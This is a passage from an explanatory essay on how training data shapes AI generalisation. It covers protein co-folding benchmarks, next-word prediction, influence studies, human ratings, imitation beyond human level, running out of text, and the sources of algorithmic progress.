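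The researchers suggested that this happens because much of the input still describes the original pocket, since changing a few amino acids is unlikely to alter which related sequences and structures a database search returns. The models did show some sensitivity to physics. When the researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with a strongly positive one, AlphaFold 3 and a model called Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of the pocket.

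### Accuracy and similarity to the training data

These altered proteins do not exist in nature, so a drug designer might care more about accuracy on real but unfamiliar ones. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, built a benchmark for this called Runs N' Poses. It contains 2,600 complexes of proteins and small molecules that became public after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for the four models tested. The researchers compared each complex with the training data using

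similarity = share of the pocket in common × overlap between the two molecules' positions and chemical features

on a scale from 0 to 100. If a training example had the same pocket but its molecule overlapped by only 40%, the similarity would be 40. A prediction counted as a success if the molecule was within 2 Å of its measured position and its distances to the surrounding protein were also accurate.

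All four models, including AlphaFold 3, did better on complexes that resembled their training data. Most new complexes resemble it, which can make this dependence hard to detect. In PoseBusters, 87% of complexes score above 50 on the same similarity scale.

To check whether unfamiliar complexes are just harder, Škrinjar and colleagues ran a conventional docking program, which searches for a good fit using approximate physics. Given the correct protein shape and pocket, it did about equally well at all levels of similarity to the training data. They also tried a method much like Chollet's lookup table, copying the molecule's position from the most similar training example and making small adjustments. On familiar complexes, this did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3, especially when they judged only the molecule's position.

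More data of the same kind did not obviously help. Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1, trained on more than 25,000 additional PDB entries but was no better on unfamiliar complexes. But models did better with molecules that appear in many different proteins in the training data, so the variety of examples may matter more than their number.

The models usually predicted the protein itself well, even when they misplaced the small molecule. Škrinjar and colleagues pointed out that AlphaFold 2 could draw on billions of evolved sequences, while co-folding models have no comparable record of how drugs bind. This is the best evidence in this case that data sources matter, because the models generalise better where they have a second source. However, predicting a protein's structure and placing a small molecule are different problems, and one may be easier to learn.

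### Models released in 2026

Isomorphic Labs (2026), DeepMind's drug-design spin-off and AlphaFold 3's co-developer, acknowledged that AlphaFold 3 can struggle with structures unlike its training examples. It reported that its new system, IsoDDE, more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses, those with similarity of 20 or less.

Isomorphic Labs has not revealed how IsoDDE works, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the company's president attributed such advances to a combination of computing power, data and algorithms. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, noted that the company had sought access to drug companies' private structures. Gabriele Corso, who helped to develop Boltz-2, doubted that private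 data was essential, because his team was finding many improvements to make with public data. If he is right, a model could learn more from the PDB than AlphaFold 3 did.

Models that outsiders can test have made less progress on unfamiliar complexes. Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, ran several on a low-similarity subset of Runs N' Poses. AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 28.9%, ahead of two 2026 models, ESMFold2 (27.8%) and Protenix-v1 (21.1%), although both slightly outperformed it on a broader test of proteins with small molecules. Combining the internal representations of four models raised Protenix's score on the unfamiliar complexes to 25.6%, which suggests that models with similar designs had learned partly different things.

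Co-folding models' predictions may reflect both physics and memorisation. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) used a technique from molecular simulation to find structures that Boltz-2 can generate but rarely does. The model produced physically reasonable changes of shape but favoured states close to the crystal structures in its training data.

### Depth without breadth

AlphaFold 3 handles more kinds of molecule than AlphaFold 2 partly because its designers found a way to train it on nearly everything in the PDB, which contains DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins. Training on one kind of molecule may also help a model with others. Škrinjar and colleagues found that co-folding models did better with small molecules resembling amino acids or the building blocks of DNA, probably because the models had learned from whole proteins and nucleic acids.

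Each system's breadth is limited to its own field, so AlphaFold cannot forecast the weather and GraphCast cannot predict protein structures. As with AlphaZero, the design is partly responsible, since AlphaFold accepts only descriptions of molecules and returns only their structures and estimates of its own accuracy. But a more flexible design would not have been enough, because the PDB records where atoms are, and a network trained only on that data could not learn to forecast rain or translate a sentence.

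## Human-written text: training data that covers many tasks at once

The Protein Data Bank records one kind of data, the three-dimensional structures of biological molecules. People write about nearly everything they do, so a large collection of text contains recipes, court rulings, translations, proofs and computer programs. A language model can learn from all of it with one objective, such as predicting the next word, because the word that actually comes next serves as the label.

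### What predicting the next word can teach

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of T tokens w₁, …, w_T, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ_t log p_θ(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1})

where p_θ is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the next token, given all the earlier ones. This is the penalty from the "Paris" example, averaged over the whole text.

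Here is an invented passage: "Ana took twelve postcards to Lima, the capital of Peru. She posted five and left the other seven on the table. While she was out, her brother hid them in a drawer. When she came back, she looked for them on the table."

After "Ana took twelve", the network can't tell that "postcards" comes next, but it can lower its average loss by giving most of the probability to plural nouns, which requires some grammar. Predicting the next word after "Lima, the capital of" requires a fact, and after "She posted five and left the other" it requires subtraction. The last word, "table", is harder to predict because the postcards are now in the drawer, and the network has to account for Ana not having seen her brother move them.

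Suppose the network gives "postcards", "Peru", "seven" and the final "table" probabilities of 0.02, 0.7, 0.25 and 0.3. The losses are 3.91, 0.36, 1.39 and 1.20, an average of 1.71. Doubling the probability of either "table" to 0.6 or "postcards" to 0.04 would lower this average by 0.17. The objective therefore gives no special weight to reasoning. A network learns to reason only as far as this helps it predict text, and a given probability for "seven" produces the same loss whether the network subtracted or had memorised a similar sentence.

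### From one objective to many tasks

Developers once trained language systems mostly for one task at a time, using labelled examples such as pairs of sentences in two languages. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and learned only to predict the text of about 8 million web pages. It could still attempt to summarise, translate and answer questions about a passage. To get a summary, a user added "TL;DR:" to the end of an article, since people on the web often write those letters before a summary. The ordinary writing on the web pages already contained many tasks, so a model that continued the text correctly also did the task. GPT-2 did most of these tasks badly compared with specialised systems.

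GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion weights and far more text. A user could show it a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, then give it a new word to translate. The weights did not change, so anything GPT-3 learned from the examples lasted only while they were in the prompt. This is a modest form of the efficient learning that Chollet had in mind, and it came from a training objective that did not explicitly include learning new tasks.

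OpenAI's researchers reported that GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition problem in their test, about 80% of the three-digit problems, and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. Fewer than 1% of the three-digit problems appeared in its training text, so it could not have memorized most of the answers. But the sharp drop in accuracy at four digits shows that it had not fully learned how to add either. GPT-3 had both more weights and more training text than GPT-2, so comparing the two models cannot show how much of the improvement came from the data.

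### Which documents a model draws on

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to tell whether models had memorised their answers or learned methods for producing them. They examined which training documents had made particular answers more likely in two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights.

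The direct test would be to remove one document, train the model again and compare the two versions. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so the researchers estimated the result with an influence function:

influence of x = −∇log p(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

The gradient ∇L(x) points in the direction that increases the loss on document x. Training on x moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The gradient of log p(answer) points in the direction that makes the answer more likely. H is a matrix that corrects for how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. A document gets a high score if training on it also makes the answer more likely. The method relies on many approximations, but a smaller-scale check supported it. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring documents from a later training phase and repeated that phase, accuracy fell more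 than when they removed random documents.

The researchers ranked 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points.

The 500 most influential documents included one that stated the answer for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Missing answers do not fully explain these low figures, because in part of the sample the researchers found answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, all in documents outside the top 500.

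The documents that influenced reasoning usually showed a method. For the slope problems, code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. There was no such overlap for most factual questions. Computer code was especially influential. Documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, appeared near the top of the reasoning rankings ten times as often as expected by chance.

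The sample was a small part of the training data, so it may have missed the most influential documents. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant. A bigger limitation for the question of generality is that documents influential for one question were often influential for others of the same type, but mostly not for questions of different types. Reusing a method with new numbers is a much narrower ability than using mathematics to get better at law. Code is the best candidate for material that helps with many tasks, since it influenced every kind of problem tested.

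### Rare subjects

If recall depends on documents that contain the fact, a model should do badly on subjects that people seldom write about. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured a similar effect in models that connect images with text. They tested 10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators on 4,029 concepts, from the tench (a freshwater fish) to brushing teeth, and counted the training examples in which each concept appeared in both the image and its caption. Performance followed the pattern

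performance ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of examples)

If b were 10 percentage points, going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept would add 10 points of accuracy. The next 10 points would take another 9,000 examples, and the 10 after that another 90,000. Most concepts are rare in every web collection the researchers examined, and many of the same concepts are missing from different collections.

The pattern persisted after the researchers removed the 50 million examples most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million. It also appeared in models trained on entirely artificial images and captions, where the researchers controlled how often each concept occurred. These results make it less likely that the pattern arises only because common concepts are easier to recognise or the training images closely resemble the test images.

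Together, the two studies suggest that a model needs examples of each fact or concept but can apply one method to many problems. This would explain why systems trained on text have broad abilities but are weak in unusual subjects. The comparison is loose, because one study tested language models and the other tested image models. Ruis and colleagues also note earlier evidence that language models reason better about problems that resemble common ones in their training data, so models seem to need many examples of a method too.

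Later experiments have tried to teach methods separately, using text generated by simple algorithms. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that particular kinds of this data strengthened particular reasoning skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on a small amount of such data first improved later training on ordinary language, code or mathematics. So models may be able to learn some of what they get from human text from generated text instead, although the models in these experiments still needed ordinary text for their knowledge of the world.

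### Human ratings

A base model may not answer a question at all, so developers also train it on feedback from people. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, describes how people give feedback on a model's outputs, sometimes only a thumbs up or thumbs down, which makes helpful answers more likely.

In a common version, a rater picks the better of two answers to the same question. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r by reducing the loss

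−log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the better answer scores 0.5 above the other, the loss is 0.47, and if it scores 2 above, the loss falls to 0.13. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, similar to the penalty that kept AlphaStar close to human play.

Human ratings can make a model's answers better than the average text it learned from, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce themselves. Ratings can also make a model much more useful. InstructGPT learned from human ratings and example answers. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many.

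But ratings contain little information about the world. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so a million comparisons supply at most a million bits, about as much as a small photo file. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, so ratings probably mostly select among abilities the model already has. Ruis and colleagues cite work that found that training on example answers mainly enhanced existing abilities.

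Ratings also depend on the rater's judgement. Kahn's example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The experts commenting on the game were sure the move was a mistake, but it proved key to AlphaGo's win. Human raters might have given it a thumbs down, and training would then have made such moves rarer. The result of a game has no such bias, and verifiers later provided a similar signal in mathematics and programming.

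### Does imitation stop at the human level?

Kahn reports that David Silver, who helped create AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks language models are constrained by human knowledge and that AI systems must work things out for themselves to go beyond it. Silver has left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on this idea. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) quotes him and Richard Sutton, another leading reinforcement learning researcher, as writing that without grounding in the real world an agent "will become an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

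In a 2026 interview with WIRED, Silver gave the example of a model trained on flat-earth texts. Such a model would learn to repeat the belief, and more text from the same writers would only reinforce it.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a mathematical version of the argument. Suppose that k people each choose actions according to their own probabilities f₁, …, f_k, and that each is equally likely to have supplied any given example. A model that imitates them perfectly learns the average, f̄ = (f₁ + … + f_k)/k. Its expected score is then the average of theirs:

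R(f̄) = (1/k) · Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the model cannot outperform the best person it copies. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that picks its actions in exactly the proportions it has learned.

Users often change those proportions with a setting called the temperature, τ. A common rule replaces each probability p with p^(1/τ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the more likely options. Suppose that every player in a chess database finds the best move in some position 40% of the time, and otherwise plays one of six bad moves at random. The model learns a probability of 0.4 for the best move and 0.1 for each bad one. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 73%, and near zero it becomes almost certain. Lowering the temperature works like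 taking a vote among the players, which the best move wins because their mistakes are split among six other moves.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with three small transformers trained on human games from the website Lichess. The models saw each game as a line of text, with no board and no statement of the rules. The first learned only from players rated up to 1,000, the second up to 1,300 and the third up to 1,500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at roughly 1,500. That put the first model about 500 points above the best players it had imitated, which means an expected score of more than 90% against them. At high temperatures this advantage disappeared, as the proof predicts.

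The gain came mainly from a few positions in each game. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one blunder, and different players blunder in different positions.

The third model did not surpass its 1,500-rated players. The researchers found that stronger groups' moves varied less, and suggested that random errors largely explain the difference between 1,000- and 1,500-rated players but do not fully explain the difference between 1,500- and 2,000-rated players. Voting cannot select a good move that too few of the players would consider. Zhang and colleagues therefore caution that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

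### Shared mistakes

Flat-earth texts are a harder case than chess blunders because all the writers make the same mistake, so following the majority would repeat it. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied when a model can do better than its sources. They trained GPT-2 on text from simulated writers, each with some true and some false beliefs about invented people and places. When each writer was right about only 20% of the facts but made independent errors, a model trained on text from 100 writers answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

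If many writers share a misconception, a model can still do well when the people who know a subject write about it more than others do. For two writers a and b, Abreu and colleagues showed that the model can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well each writer answers a question, g is the share of text on that question which comes from them, and E is the average over all the test questions. In other words, the better-informed writer must tend to be the one who writes more.

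Even if nobody knows the answer, a model could combine what different people know. One writer might report which town a woman was born in and another which country that town is in, and a model trained on both could then name her country of birth. A flat-earth library could contain similar clues. Sailors might describe ships whose hulls disappear over the horizon before their masts, and astronomers might draw the round shadow that the Earth casts on the Moon. Inferring from these reports that the Earth is round would be a much bigger step than joining two facts, and the false belief would appear far more often than the clues.

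Text also contains tide tables, eclipse dates and laboratory results, which depend on the world rather than on their writers' opinions. To predict new entries in an eclipse table accurately, a model would need a better account of the sky than a flat-earth writer could give. The next-word objective rewards such predictions, although a network might memorise the table instead. Silver's argument is therefore most convincing where the text contains no evidence that could correct the writers' mistake, and someone would have to make a new observation. Models trained only on old text offer a way to test how much a model can work out from the evidence its writers had.

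### How much text is left

Human writing covers many subjects, but the supply is limited. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for the value of training on the same text repeatedly. It projected that, if trends continued, developers would use the whole stock to train language models between 2026 and 2032. They would do so earlier if they "overtrained" models, which means using more text than is most efficient for a model's size so that a smaller, cheaper model performs well.

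The range is wide, but the amount of data used for training is growing so fast that a much larger stock would not delay the date by much. In 2024, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Semafor (*Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*) that the amount of data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year, while the amount used for training was growing by 200%, which means tripling each year. At that rate, training sets would grow from 15 trillion tokens to more than 300 trillion within three years, and a stock three times as large would last only one year longer.

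The estimate leaves out private messages, company records and other non-public text, and it doesn't measure how useful the remaining text would be. If language models followed the same pattern as the image models that Udandarao and colleagues tested, a twentyfold increase in examples of every subject would improve performance only about 1.3 times as much as the last tenfold increase did. Text about rare subjects could run short well before the total does, because a developer who has already used every public document about an obscure language cannot find ten times as many.

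## Whether past breakthroughs followed new data sources

Public text may run short within a few years, so the next large advance in AI might have to draw on another source of data. Some researchers think the field has always progressed this way, with abilities improving quickly while developers exploit a new source of training data, then more slowly until another becomes available.

### Four histories of the field

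Alexander Wissner-Gross's 2016 Edge essay on datasets and algorithms is based on six cases. The ages below are measured at the time of each advance.

| Advance | Key algorithm | Age in years | Key dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition (1994) | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess (1997) | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
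| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation (2005) | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news pages | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!* (2011) | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, from Wikipedia and elsewhere | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies images (2014) | Convolutional neural network | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player (2015) | Q-learning | 23 | More than 50 Atari games | 2 |
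| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggested that good published algorithms often go unused until a suitable dataset becomes available, and that developing datasets might therefore bring breakthroughs about ten times faster.

Jack Morris updated the idea in a 2025 essay that Freethink reprinted. He listed four breakthroughs that each let models learn at scale from a source they had not used before. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, learned from ImageNet in 2012, and transformers, introduced in 2017, made it possible to learn from the text of the web. Training on human ratings, which Morris dated to InstructGPT in 2022, let models learn from people's judgements of good writing. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, learned from verifiers. Morris regarded the underlying methods as old, tracing the usual pretraining loss to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s and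 the reinforcement learning used in the last two breakthroughs to methods from 1992. He thought that without the transformer, researchers might have trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time, on the web instead.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton divided the history differently. In their era of simulation, systems such as AlphaZero mastered closed problems with exact rewards. Language models, which came in the era of human data, have far more range but cannot discover knowledge for themselves as AlphaZero did. Silver and Sutton expected an era of experience to combine the two strengths, with agents learning mainly from the results of their own actions. They pointed to AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.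 Their chart of the eras plots roughly how much of the field's effort and computation went into reinforcement learning, not what the systems could do.

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, spoke of "peak data" and compared training data to fossil fuel because there is only one internet (The Decoder). In the same talk, he predicted that pretraining in its present form would end (Maginative, *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*). In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research with much bigger computers. He later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements but that something important would still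 be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

Morris and Sutskever both expected text to run out. Morris wanted a new source of data, while Sutskever thought the most fundamental problem was that models generalise much worse than people do, which more data would not necessarily fix. The accounts also divide the history differently. Morris treated web text and human ratings as separate stages, Silver and Sutton put them in one era, and Sutskever drew his line at 2020, when developers began to scale up a recipe they already had. If the historical record showed the stages clearly, these accounts would probably agree more about when each one begins.

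### Counting only the successes

Wissner-Gross's averages depend heavily on how he dated the two columns. He dated each algorithm to an early ancestor, although by his own description five of the six systems used a variant of it, and he dated several of the datasets to the version the system actually used. GoogLeNet's designers published a new kind of convolutional network in 2014, so an equally fair age for the algorithm would be zero years, against four for ImageNet. DeepMind first described its variant of Q-learning in 2013, the same year the journal paper on the Arcade Learning Environment (the collection of Atari games in the table) came out, so the gap disappears there too. The games themselves were decades old, but AI Engineer's *RL environments and simulators* explains that the Arcade Learning Environment gave programs a new, common interface for playing them.

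Deep Blue is an odd entry on the list because it won mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chips. The grandmaster games helped mostly with its openings, and many historians of chess programs would dispute that those games were the key ingredient.

AlphaFold 2, which came after the essay, reverses the pattern. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971, and AlphaFold 2's network borrows heavily from the transformer of 2017, so in 2020 the database was 49 years old and the algorithm was three years old. A defender of Wissner-Gross could reasonably choose a later starting date for the data, because the archive held only seven structures when it opened and AlphaFold needed the 100,000 that laboratories later added. But one could also choose later starting dates for most of the algorithms in the table.

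A more serious problem is that the table lists only successes. Testing whether new datasets bring breakthroughs also requires counting the datasets that brought none. In 2008, a year before ImageNet appeared, researchers released Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million small pictures with rough labels. It was more than 50 times as large as the ImageNet collection in the table, but it led to nothing like AlexNet. In 2016 OpenAI released Universe, which let programs use more than 1,000 games and websites through a simulated screen, keyboard and mouse. Companies now train agents in very similar environments, but Universe produced no general agent at the time.

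Human ratings also took years to matter. In 2017, five years before InstructGPT, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human preferences to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Ratings could already be collected then, but no language model was good enough to become a useful assistant by training on them.

The best counterexample is in Wissner-Gross's own table. Google's 2005 translation system drew on 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, while GPT-3, fifteen years later, trained on about 300 billion. Google was already using this source, in six times the quantity, and the result was a translation system. The comparison is rough, because GPT-3's tokens are often pieces of words and OpenAI filtered its text more carefully. But the bigger difference was the method. Language models like Google's counted how often short runs of words occurred, so they could not connect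 a question with an answer several sentences later.

This nearly refutes the source-alone claim. It also contradicts the simple version of the stage account, in which a breakthrough comes soon after a new data source becomes available. The ceiling claim could still be true, because the text may have contained the breadth all along, before there was a network and enough computing power to make use of it.

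Wissner-Gross also wrote in 2016 that, given the right datasets, existing algorithms and hardware might already be enough for machines to complete standardised exams within a few years. GPT-4 passed many such exams in 2023, but it was a transformer, a design that did not exist in 2016, and it used far more computing power than anyone had then.

All six of his systems were also specialized, so the table could explain the timing of breakthroughs without explaining why some systems are more general than others.

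### Data, processors and design in AlexNet

AlexNet is the first of Morris's breakthroughs, and enough is known about it to see what each ingredient contributed. The yearly ImageNet contest gave entrants about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses for each test picture and failed if none was correct. The winning programs failed on 28% of pictures in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, which failed on about 16% when trained on the contest's photographs alone and 15% when trained with extra ImageNet pictures. That year's runner-up failed on 26%.

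The photographs had hardly changed in three years, so they cannot explain the sudden drop by themselves, but the network did depend on them. Its 60 million weights were enough to memorise a great many pictures, and it did badly on new ones until its designers found ways to get more out of the data. They cropped and mirrored each photograph to make up to 2,048 versions, and switched off a random half of the units in some layers at every training step.

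AlexNet also depended on its processors. Training took five to six days on two video-game graphics cards, whose memory limited the size of the network. That model had gone on sale in November 2010, only two years earlier. By Wissner-Gross's method, the hardware was newer than the dataset, and a table of processors and breakthroughs might look as persuasive as his table of datasets.

AlexNet's design also contributed. Its units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. In a small test, a network of these units reached the same training error about six times faster than one with the older units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve. Training runs already lasted most of a week, so this speedup could determine whether an experiment was practical.

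Because each factor made the others more useful, there is no simple way to divide the credit. One method from game theory, the Shapley value, averages what a factor adds over every order in which the factors could have arrived. For example, more data alone might raise a score by 2 points, more computation alone by 4, and both together by 20. Data then adds 2 if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 9. Computation adds 4 if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, so its value is 11.

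*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied this method to ImageNet results and found that better algorithms had mattered roughly as much as more computation. The estimated ranges were wide: 25 to 70% of the gains came from algorithms, 30 to 55% from computation and 10 to 30% from the amount of data. Many image classifiers of the period were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, which limited how much of the gains could be attributed to data.

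Image recognition improved considerably while the photographs stayed the same. The winning error rate in the contest fell below 7% in 2014 and below 4% in 2015, as networks became deeper and computers faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI analysis which found that, by 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation than AlexNet had used. The paper also mentions an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and cut its errors by 60%, using modern training techniques and the original model size. ImageNet may have made AlexNet possible, but systems trained on the same dataset can keep improving for years after its release.

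### Why better data counts as better algorithms

Ho and colleagues tried to apportion progress in language models. They began with a standard formula for the loss of a model with N weights trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that no amount of training could remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. They then let each weight and each token count for more as the years pass:

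N_eff = N · e^(a·(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b·(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year in which a model appeared, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which models make better use of weights and tokens. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, which researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles and a collection of mostly newspaper text. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, matching a 2014 model's performance in 2023 took about 1/22,000 of the computation. Over the same period, the computation that developers used grew about a millionfold, which on a logarithmic scale is slightly under two-thirds of the combined growth in computation and efficiency.

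The formula includes the number of tokens but nothing about their content. Suppose that in 2020 a developer needs 40 billion tokens of raw web pages to reach some loss, and in 2023 needs only 10 billion tokens of well-chosen pages, with the same network and the same code. D has fallen to a quarter at the same loss, and only the date is left in the formula to explain the improvement, so it is counted as algorithmic progress. Economists face a similar problem when they credit technology with whatever growth remains after they have counted workers and machines. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot separate better text from better use of text.

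Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold saving by experiment. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements individually reduced computation by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together, including the move from an LSTM to a transformer, reduced computation by only a factor of 7.9.

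Then they trained a range of LSTMs and transformers, the largest with 29 million weights, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the two curves to the scale of 2023 gave the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and the amount of text added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360, and the transformer and the better balance account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

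This is the closest thing to a test of Morris's remark about LSTMs. Researchers could perhaps have learned from the web without the transformer, but if the curves hold, the same result would have required hundreds of times as much computation by 2023. Few companies could have paid for that, so the difference is hard to call minor. But the curves may not hold at that scale, since the largest experiments were several orders of magnitude smaller than the models of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues also note that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

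They ran no experiments on datasets. Their total is smaller than the full 22,000-fold saving by a factor of 6.5, and better data is one of several things that might explain the difference. Even if data explained all of it, data would account for only about a fifth of the full saving on a logarithmic scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* appears to show the opposite, since newer text accounts for about two-thirds of the total in its figures.

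Most of the conflict arises because the studies cover different periods. The oldest recipe in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* is GPT-2's, from 2019, which was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest algorithmic gain. Gundlach and colleagues also found that changes to the transformer after 2017 added little and that their benefit did not grow with scale. The available evidence suggests that the switch to the transformer dominated progress before 2019, and that better-chosen text has contributed more than new recipes since then, at least in small models.

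All of these numbers are uncertain. Anson Ho reviewed them for Epoch AI in February 2026 and put the current saving at around 10 times a year, but thought anything from 2 to 50 was plausible. He also conceded that a critic, Parker Whitfill, had found a flaw in his earlier method, which could mean the true rate is much lower. At 10 times a year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient, although the two designs do not look that different. Ho thought better data and the growing advantage of some designs at scale both helped to explain this, but he was still not sure the numbers made sense. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also notes that three similar-looking published rates measure different things, since two concern the cost of training a model and the third the cost of running it.

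Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* bears more directly on generality. It compares two models with almost the same design, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. Qwen3 is far better on standard tests, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to its training data. That data is larger and contains a great deal of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions resembling the tests. He guesses that Llama 2 would do better on obscure forum posts from 2008 or the history of internet spam, which nobody measures. He has no experiment to support this, and describes his evidence as "theoretically just vibes".

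The experiment with old and new text collections gives him some support. One collection, the Pile, combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions. Models trained on it did much worse on the ten tests than models trained on OpenWebText, a small set of pages that Reddit users had recommended. The more varied collection looked worse because the tests were in ordinary English and did not cover most of what models learned from sources such as patents and code.

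If Millidge is right, some of what counts as progress in data has made the training data more like the tests. That makes models more useful, since people want help with mathematics and code, but it is different from learning to handle tasks nobody prepared them for. By Chollet's standard, it might not be progress in intelligence at all. Ho was less worried because he saw at least some of the gains carry over to other work.

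### What developers turned to after text

Morris expected the fifth breakthrough to come from a new data source and thought video or robots were the most likely. He argued that video holds far more information than text, including physics and tone of voice, and noted that Google owns YouTube. He also expected researchers to spend 2025 and 2026 searching for everything a verifier could check.

The second forecast has been more accurate so far. Companies did train video generators on large amounts of footage, and in 2025 DeepMind researchers reported that one of them, Veo 3, could outline objects and solve simple mazes without being trained for those tasks. But much of the new spending on training data for language models went into *environments*, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act and a program checks the result. For example, a model might have to return a jacket in a copy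 of an online shop and get the refund paid to the right card. The program then checks the shop's database for the refund.

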